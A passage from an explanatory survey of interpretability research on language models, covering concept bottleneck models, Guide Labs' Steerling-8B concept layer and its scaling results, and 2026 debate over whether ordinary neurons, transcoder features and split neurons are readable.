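Here a is the amount the connection adds to each token's score, and the variance weights each token by the probability the model assigns it. Suppose a connection adds 2 to the score of one token and nothing to the others. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and the effectiveness is 0.5. If its probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 0.0002. This measure is related to the earlier "saliency" used in Optimal Brain Damage.

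An effective connection can still do harm, so the researchers also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rose when they removed the connection. The most effective connections nearly always helped. Moderately effective connections included both helpful and harmful ones, and it took a lot of data to tell them apart.

| Connections kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
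| 15% | 0.07 |

Removing most of the connections therefore did little harm to the predictions, but 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, or 17 times as many numbers as the original model had. Keeping only 1%, which is roughly the original model's count, made the predictions much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking them would make the model much sparser. They think it would help more to describe the model in different units. For example, if the model treats many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

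## 2020–2026: models that compute through named concepts

Weight-sparse training makes a network's connections easier to trace, but someone still has to work out afterward what each part means. With concept bottleneck models, designers first choose a list of concepts with ordinary names, then train the network to base its predictions on them.

### Predicting from a list of concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the network has two stages:

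input → concept values → prediction

The first stage estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and the second predicts the answer from those estimates alone. If the second stage is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the estimates. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the answer. Training uses one loss for errors in the concept estimates and another for errors in the final prediction.

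Suppose such a model recognises ducks in photographs using two concepts. The numbers here are invented:

duck score = 3 × webbed feet − 2 × hooked bill

In one photograph the duck's feet are under water. The first stage gives 0.1 for webbed feet and 0.2 for a hooked bill, so the score is −0.1, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 48%. A birdwatcher who knows this bird has webbed feet changes the 0.1 to 1. The score rises to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. The birdwatcher has corrected the answer without retraining the model or knowing how it processes pixels.

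The correction works because the prediction uses only the listed concepts, but this also limits accuracy. If two species of duck match on every listed concept, the model can't tell them apart, while an ordinary network might distinguish them by an unlisted detail. In their 2026 survey of intrinsic methods, Gao and colleagues report that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason.

### Leakage

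A concept's value can also carry information beyond what its name describes. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues examined this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. It can arise when both stages train together. Suppose the duck model must also distinguish mallards from teals. Both have webbed feet, but the first stage could give that concept a value of 0.95 for mallards and 0.85 for teals. The concept loss would hardly change, because both values are close to 1, and the second stage could separate the species by checking whether the value was above 0.9. If a birdwatcher then corrected a teal's 0.85 to 1, the model would classify it as a mallard.

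Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its numerical contribution to the output would still be correct, and changing its value would have exactly the predicted effect. Only the name would be wrong, so intervening on the concept might not reveal the error.

Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the second stage separately, on the correct concept labels. The final loss then can't influence the first stage, so training doesn't push that stage to encode extra information in its concept estimates. The drawback is that the second stage learns from correct labels but has to work with the first stage's imperfect estimates when someone uses the model.

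### Side channels

To recover the lost accuracy, Mahinpei and colleagues, and later Marton Havasi and colleagues, gave the second stage some additional values that have no names:

prediction = f(named concepts, unnamed values)

This side channel can carry the details missing from the concept list. But if it carries enough to predict the answer by itself, the second stage can bypass the named concepts, and correcting one will have little effect on the answer. Designers therefore add training penalties to keep the concepts in use. According to Gao and colleagues, the 2025 language model CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from its side channel.

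Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list can encode nuances, such as the different meanings of a word, but longer lists also leave more room for leakage.

### A concept library for general text

A bird classifier can manage with a short list of concepts. A general language model needs a very long one, and somebody has to label its training text. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs automated this in three steps:

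1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent. The language model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text, and ran it on about 11 billion chunks.

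The final library has 33,732 entries. Most are subjects, from broad themes to narrow technical topics, and about 80 describe tone.

To test the names, the researchers showed people the words that were unusually common in text with each of 100 concepts. People recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72.

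So the names usually summarise the words well, but the labels on individual chunks are less reliable. When a language model judged the labels assigned to new text, it gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 meant the concept was moderately present. These tests also involve only the text and its labels, so they can't show what a model trained on that data will learn.

### An exact split of every score

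Guide Labs announced its main model, Steerling-8B, in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Most of it is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers, though it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer.

At that point an ordinary language model has a list of numbers, h, called the hidden state. It multiplies h by a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

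h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model multiplies each named concept's learned direction by an activation between 0 and 1. Another 101,196 directions are not named in advance, and training determines what they represent. The residual is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

For an invented example with two dimensions, let h be (1.5, 1.6) and the vector for the token "court" be (1, 2). The score is 1.5 × 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 4.7, and it might split like this:

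| Part | Activation | Direction | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant law (named) | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 2.7 |
| Coffee (named) | 0.1 | (1, −1) | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.6 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.7 |

The last step is linear, so setting "tenant law" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 2.7. LIME can only estimate such effects.

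### Training the concepts to match their names

Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the usual one for predicting text. The concept loss compares the named activations with the library's labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so the researchers calculate the probability that it appears at least once:

chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

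Each k is the concept's activation at one token, and one strong activation is enough to satisfy the label. For example, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.

The second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the residual. The third penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

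To limit leakage, the researchers adapted Koh's remedy. Early in training, they built the named part from the correct labels. They then gradually moved to using the model's own estimates half the time, and switched to them completely only in a later, shorter stage. When they made the complete switch early in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it predicted text just as well, but its concepts matched their names much less closely. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promoted fitted its name, and the average levelled off at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the slower schedule.

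### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts in the explanation belong to the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of change |
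| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its part encodes |
| Coverage | The named and unnamed parts explain at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

The first three conditions are about cause and effect, and the last two are about meaning. Leakage violates the interpretation condition but can leave the first three intact. Agreement resembles the stricter test of understanding used throughout the field, but it applies only to a chosen kind of explanation and a chosen set of changes. Madsen and colleagues say their definition does not imply "total mechanistic transparency" or cover every neuron and attention head.

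Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition exactly for changes to the final sum. The evidence on interpretation is weaker. A language model rated how well concepts matched the tokens they promote, and the average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 meant a partial match and 4 a good match with minor noise.

To measure coverage, the researchers add up the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and divide by the total including the residual:

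coverage = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the "court" example, this is (2.6 + 1.5) / (2.6 + 1.5 + 0.6), or about 0.87. The average for Steerling-8B is 0.876. Both figures include unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so the share from named concepts alone is lower, at 55% in the example.

The measure also uses the absolute values of contributions. If the named concepts contributed +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, coverage would be 91%, even though the concepts' contributions would cancel out and the residual would equal the whole score.

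### What the residual allows

The residual is also a side channel that lets through whatever the concepts miss. The model calculates it by subtracting the concepts from h, so adding the concepts and the residual always gives h. Suppose the model in the example had failed to detect that the text was about tenant law. The activation would be 0 instead of 0.9, the residual would grow from (0.2, 0.2) to (1.1, 1.1), and the score for "court" would still be 4.7.

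The split would be just as exact if the concept directions were random, so its exactness is no evidence that the model relies on these concepts. The error terms in attribution graphs raise the same problem. The residual also makes the concepts native to the model only in a limited sense. They are terms in the final sum, but a mistake in detecting one doesn't change the prediction unless someone intervenes.

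*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, on Guide Labs' website, describes the direct path from the hidden state to the output as "removed", but the residual in effect restores it. Training still discourages the model from depending on the residual by randomly dropping it 10% of the time at first and 30% later.

Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the residual, again with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Everything then had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts, so coverage was 100% by design. The model predicted text markedly worse throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers judged this drop in performance too large and kept the residual. This is their most direct measurement of how much a strict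 bottleneck reduces performance, though the model could still use a hundred thousand unnamed concepts.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

The paper's main claim is that the concept layer adds a "small, fixed" offset instead of a cost that grows with the model. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in hidden tokens, each with and without the concept layer. They chose four compute budgets for each version, trained models of several sizes at every budget, and fitted a curve to the lowest losses:

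lowest loss ≈ a × computeᵇ

The exponent b is negative, and a more negative value means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | b without concepts | b with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Filling in | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

The reported offset is this shift in the exponents, not a difference in loss at equal compute. But curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. Taken literally, these results imply that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others.

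Madsen and colleagues suspect instead that the smallest concept models perform unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The library is the same size for every model, so the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the fitted curves are a poor way to estimate how much performance a large model loses by using concepts.

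The compute budgets listed in the paper span less than its stated "three orders of magnitude". They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for models without concepts, a 17-fold range, and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with them, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets, but the comparison doesn't include a model of that size without concepts.

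A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than predicted but close enough to support the claim that larger models of this kind are feasible. This comparison doesn't measure how much better the same model would have been without the concept layer.

The interpretability measures also improved with compute in the small models. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated the named and unnamed parts better, and more training text improved the match between concepts and their names. In Steerling-8B, coverage and the match with names were slightly lower than predicted from compute. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts was also lower than predicted, but it nearly doubled when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. These measures cover only the concept layer, so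 they don't show whether the 32 layers before it become easier to understand with scale.

### Steerling-8B beside other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more training compute. These are the averages over seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
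| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the paper's "approximately 10%". Two weak models lower that average, and the other four are all at least 8 points ahead of Steerling-8B. LLaDA, the most similar in design because it also fills in hidden tokens, leads by about 10 points.

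The gap is wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 over six tests, about 26% lower than the average of 45.4 for five other models.

Some of these gaps must come from the smaller training budget, and some from the training text, which initially contained little mathematics or code. The comparison therefore can't show how much the concept layer itself hurts performance. It does show that a language model with such a layer can work at this size.

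### Steering and tracing in practice

If a named direction is labeled correctly, adding it to the model's activations should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and again for quality, and they combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, as AxBench did for sparse autoencoders.

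| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them, because the model's training had not included such changes. This violated their validity condition. They then trained the model to respond to added concepts, which improved both scores. Steering now brought out the concept more strongly than prompting had, but it lowered quality, and the combined score was no better. The extra training also weakens the result as evidence about ordinary predictions, since it taught the model to respond to these particular directions.

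Guide Labs also wants users to be able to trace an output to training data. Its system searches for training chunks that the model represents in a similar way, but Madsen and colleagues state that it does not estimate whether those chunks caused the output. The company's chief executive is less careful in *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, with additions from March 2026), an essay that describes tracing "which specific training documents drove" an output and calls the model "fully transparent by design".

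The essay also reports that suppressing certain concepts reduced the model's rate of harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. If this holds up, a concept layer could make unwanted behaviour easier to correct, though 29% is still a high rate.

### What stays hidden, and who has checked

The concept layer explains only the last step. It might show that "tenant law" added 2.7 to the score for "court", but not how the model identified the passage as being about tenant law, or whether its reasoning about the law was correct. Rudin's bird-recognition networks had the same limitation.

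The library also suits some predictions better than others. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it consists mostly of topics. A topic is a natural explanation for the word "court", but not for a pronoun, a closing bracket or the answer to a sum. The model has to make many of these predictions with unnamed concepts, which people must interpret afterwards. Adebayo reports finding one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. Interpreting these concepts is much like labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder, except that the concepts were trained together with the model.

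In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, an outside commenter raised the related worry that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The additive layer partly addresses this, because each contribution is a term in the score. But the worry is reasonable, because the residual can make up for a concept that the model misses. A useful test would be to find texts where the concept layer misidentifies the subject and check whether the model's predictions reflect the mistake.

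All the results above come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announces the launch of a platform built on Steerling-8B, with access initially by invitation. Outsiders can download the model's weights and test it, and in Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer describes running it on a desktop computer. But the software package that Guide Labs released with the model does not include the training code, so outsiders would have to write their own to repeat the scaling experiments.

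### Five families of intrinsic design

Gao and colleagues divide intrinsic designs for language models into five families, and Steerling-8B belongs mainly to the second:

- Functional transparency builds a model from operations that people can read directly, such as the curves in an additive model.
- Concept alignment ties a model's internal values to concepts that people understand, as concept bottlenecks do.
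- Representational decomposability separates a representation into parts that can change independently, as in Backpack language models, which give each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict from a weighted sum of them.
- Explicit modularization divides the network into specialised modules, often called experts, with a router that chooses which ones process each input.
- Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard transformer to use few connections or activations, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse models.

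The families overlap, and Steerling-8B also uses an idea from the third family by separating its named and unnamed parts. Its concept layer takes far less compute than weight sparsity, but the transformer before that layer remains as dense as any other.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure intrinsic interpretability, so it is hard to say which family gives more understanding relative to its drawbacks. Gao and colleagues note that most evaluations rely on indirect measures such as sparsity, which don't guarantee that the parts mean anything to a person. They recommend using post-hoc tools to test models that are meant to be transparent. Those tools would also be the only way to study the 32 layers before the concepts in Steerling-8B.

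## Late 2026: whether ordinary neurons are readable as they are

Guide Labs added a concept layer to its model, OpenAI trained models whose weights were mostly zero, and Anthropic fitted sparse copies, because they thought the neurons of an ordinary language model were too mixed to read. In 2026 several research groups questioned this. If ordinary neurons are readable, people can study the network directly, without making the model less capable or relying on a surrogate that could misrepresent it.

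The evidence concerns three claims that are easy to confuse: people can label most neurons, a model needs only a few of them for each token, and people can understand the whole computation. Someone could label every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. An MLP layer calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies compared SAE features with the numbers in this shorter list, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues argue that the studies should have used the activations instead. Circuits traced with the activations were about 100 times smaller than those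 traced with the shorter list.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Integrated Gradients, the usual method, can be noisy in deep models. Their alternative, called RelP, holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for one sentence, much as attribution graphs do. It then needs only one backward pass:

importance = change in the neuron's activation × effect of a small change on the output

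The first term compares two versions of a sentence. After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb should be "have", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should be "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked the neurons on 300 such pairs and tested the ranking on 40 more. They kept the top neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

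share kept = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference with the full model − preference with no neurons)

The preference is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit left on, the share kept is 0.95. The reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, should remove nearly all of the preference.

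About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 did almost perfectly on both tests. SAE features needed circuits of about the same size. The researchers also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

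The circuits are small partly because the question is narrow. Averaging a neuron's activation over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The test also shows that the neurons matter without showing that a person can say what each one means.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recorded which neurons mattered for ten million prompts in the same Llama model, without choosing a task first, and looked for groups that repeatedly mattered together. One group has six neurons in six different layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. The study used KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions don't change, to measure the effect of removing neurons. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those six layers, except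 four that are always on, gave only 0.053. If the model had been certain of the next word, removing the six would cut that word's probability to 0.7%, while removing the others would cut it to 95%.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

The idea reached a much wider audience in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. He was one of the researchers who introduced superposition in 2020 with examples from InceptionV1, and he argues in the essay that they misread those examples.

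The most famous example was a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. This explanation is testable, because the neuron should then also respond to V shapes on other objects. The explanation would also have to account for the cat legs that activated the neuron.

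The other example was a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers took this to mean that the network stored the feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit like it. This is a serious objection, since storing a feature is useless if nothing retrieves it. But it applies to the InceptionV1 example, not to the toy networks of 2022, which did store unrelated features in overlapping directions and recover them.

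Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He blames the earlier difficulty on the original design, which made the later layers "overflow", and on the weak tools available at the time.

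Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several more specific ones. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small networks should instead have combined unrelated things in single neurons. In this case readability was a by-product of changes meant to improve learning, so it didn't involve the usual loss of capability. The percentages depend on what he counts as easy to interpret, though anyone can browse the network's neurons online.

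### Counting a neuron's jobs

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. In most recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

g acts as a gate. When it is strongly positive, the activation can be large in either direction, and the neuron pushes the residual stream one way or the opposite way. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and each can have its own meaning. A researcher who ignores the sign may therefore see two unrelated meanings in one neuron.

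Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

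He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

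A mixture can also seem arbitrary because the observer lacks the right concept. Comments on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* give the example of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Entropy rises when two separate gases mix, and also in situations that look quite different, so someone who had never heard of it might decide that a neuron tracking it was polysemantic.

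Both ideas make it harder to test the claim that neurons are clean. With enough steps, a reader can link almost any two things, and one who expects a link will probably find it. Watching a neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence because it shows which meaning came first and which came next.

The 90% also depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgement. The tools can also be wrong. One reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide.

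### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter tests. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few blocks of its neurons for each token. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, instead of asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

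AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them in words. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but it only had to distinguish those passages from random text. Almost any description that mentioned Colorado would be enough to separate a passage about Denver from a random one, while separating it from a passage about Utah would require a more precise description. In the study by Chiaburu and colleagues, people describing features of a vision model found it hardest to tell when a feature would stay off.

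The second model also used the descriptions to predict activations token by token. Replacing a neuron's real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This test is better because it measures the effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

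Another way to label a neuron is by what it adds to the residual stream. This can be simpler than what activates it, because a neuron always writes along the same direction, however varied its inputs are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

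A label can still depend on the examples that a researcher happened to choose. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are better, but proposes a way to make readings of neurons comparable. To find neurons for Python's "for" loop, the method generates one set of programs with loops and another where the word "for" appears in some other role, such as in a comment. It then calculates

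response = (average activation in loops − average elsewhere) / neuron's usual spread

If the averages are 2.6 and 0.6 and the usual spread is 1, the response is 2. Repeating the measurement with newly generated programs shows how much of that figure is noise. Of the 188 parts of Python tested this way, 19 failed the basic checks, so their results can't be interpreted.

### Transcoder features that are really neurons

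Researchers had built transcoders because they thought neurons were unreadable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity of more than about 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In Gemma 3, the share in late layers rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. A transcoder learns only to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so nothing in its training identifies the individual neurons. It finds them anyway, which is good evidence that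 they are natural units of the layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also conclude that only neuron features reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. This holds fairly well for their smallest dictionary, where about 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million features, however, neuron features were only about half of those that recurred (10,500 of 22,000).

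They then compared a layer's strongest neurons with transcoder features directly:

| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Keeping the model's predictions unchanged | Neurons, after a small trained correction |
| Reproducing the layer's output | Transcoders |
| Having one meaning at the strongest activations | About equal |
| Having one meaning across all activations | Transcoders |
| Detecting particular two-word phrases | Transcoders |

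The first two results suggest that some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour. The last result shows a gap in what neurons can express. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never was. Neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard test of detecting the same phrases, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron represents the phrase. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the chosen neuron was most active on the right phrase 20% of the time.

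Transcoders also have an advantage in early layers, where few of their features match single neurons. The case for reading neurons directly is therefore strongest in late layers and for strong activations.

### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. In November, a group posting as inneratom-ai tested whether this held for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep each model's loss increase within the same 2.9%.

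In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, meaning those that run all their neurons for every token:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
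| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models are thus sparser as a percentage, but following everything behind one token in them would take more reading. These numbers are consistent with the 100-neuron circuit for verbs, because that circuit only had to preserve a choice between two words, while here the model had to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The 2.9% limit on the rise in loss is arbitrary. It allows a smaller absolute rise in larger models, whose loss starts lower, and this may explain some of the growth.

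The original 92.2% figure also left out a block of neurons that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted this block, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

The model's design may also matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested twelve models and found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when few experts run at once. But inneratom-ai found that some of this selectivity comes from the router, which assigns tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only legal text will seem to specialize in law. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on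 the token.

### Neurons that still seem worth splitting

Some recent work on image models still finds neurons with unrelated meanings. In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, show a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Their method splits such a neuron into parts:

1. Find the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each region, calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, which is its activation times its weight.
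3. Group regions with similar patterns of contributions. Dogs and violins should fall into different groups because different units detect them.
4. Make one new unit for each group. Give it the weights that matter mainly for that group, and divide the remaining weights equally.

Suppose a neuron computes

4 × fur + 4 × strings + 1 × brown

DUNE might split it into a dog unit and a violin unit:

dog unit = 4 × fur + 0.5 × brown

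violin unit = 4 × strings + 0.5 × brown

The two new units always add up to the original neuron, so the network's output doesn't change and there is no reconstruction error. As with the concept layer in Steerling-8B, this would be true even if the method had divided the weights at random. The evidence that the split is meaningful is that each new unit responds to images that are more alike than those the original neuron responds to. Bağcı and colleagues report that DUNE equals or beats other methods on this measure, including sparse autoencoders.

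Cammarata might reply that the dogs, violins and oceans are linked in a way nobody has noticed, or that DINOv2's design has faults like InceptionV1's. DUNE's results don't rule out either, but they do show that splitting neurons can make them easier to describe while keeping the exactness of working with the original network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* adds evidence against relying on single neurons. In its user study of AlexNet, an older image network, people found the main directions of variation in the network's activations easier to interpret than its most important neurons.

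### From labels to the whole computation

The strongest criticism of the essay was about how much it would matter if Cammarata were right. According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and objected that the essay would give the public too rosy a view of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

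Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. By its own strict standard, Hilton's organisation does not yet fully understand a network with 432 parameters. Even an accurate list of labels would not meet that standard, because it doesn't let anyone estimate how often the network is right. Labels for MLP neurons also leave out the attention heads. Arora and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed when they ranked neurons, so their circuits don't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another.

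According to Newsroom America, Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Even if every neuron were labeled, a concept that exists only as a pattern across many neurons could be missing from the labels.

Labels that work on ordinary text may also fail on unusual text, which is where safety researchers most need them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should help us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would.

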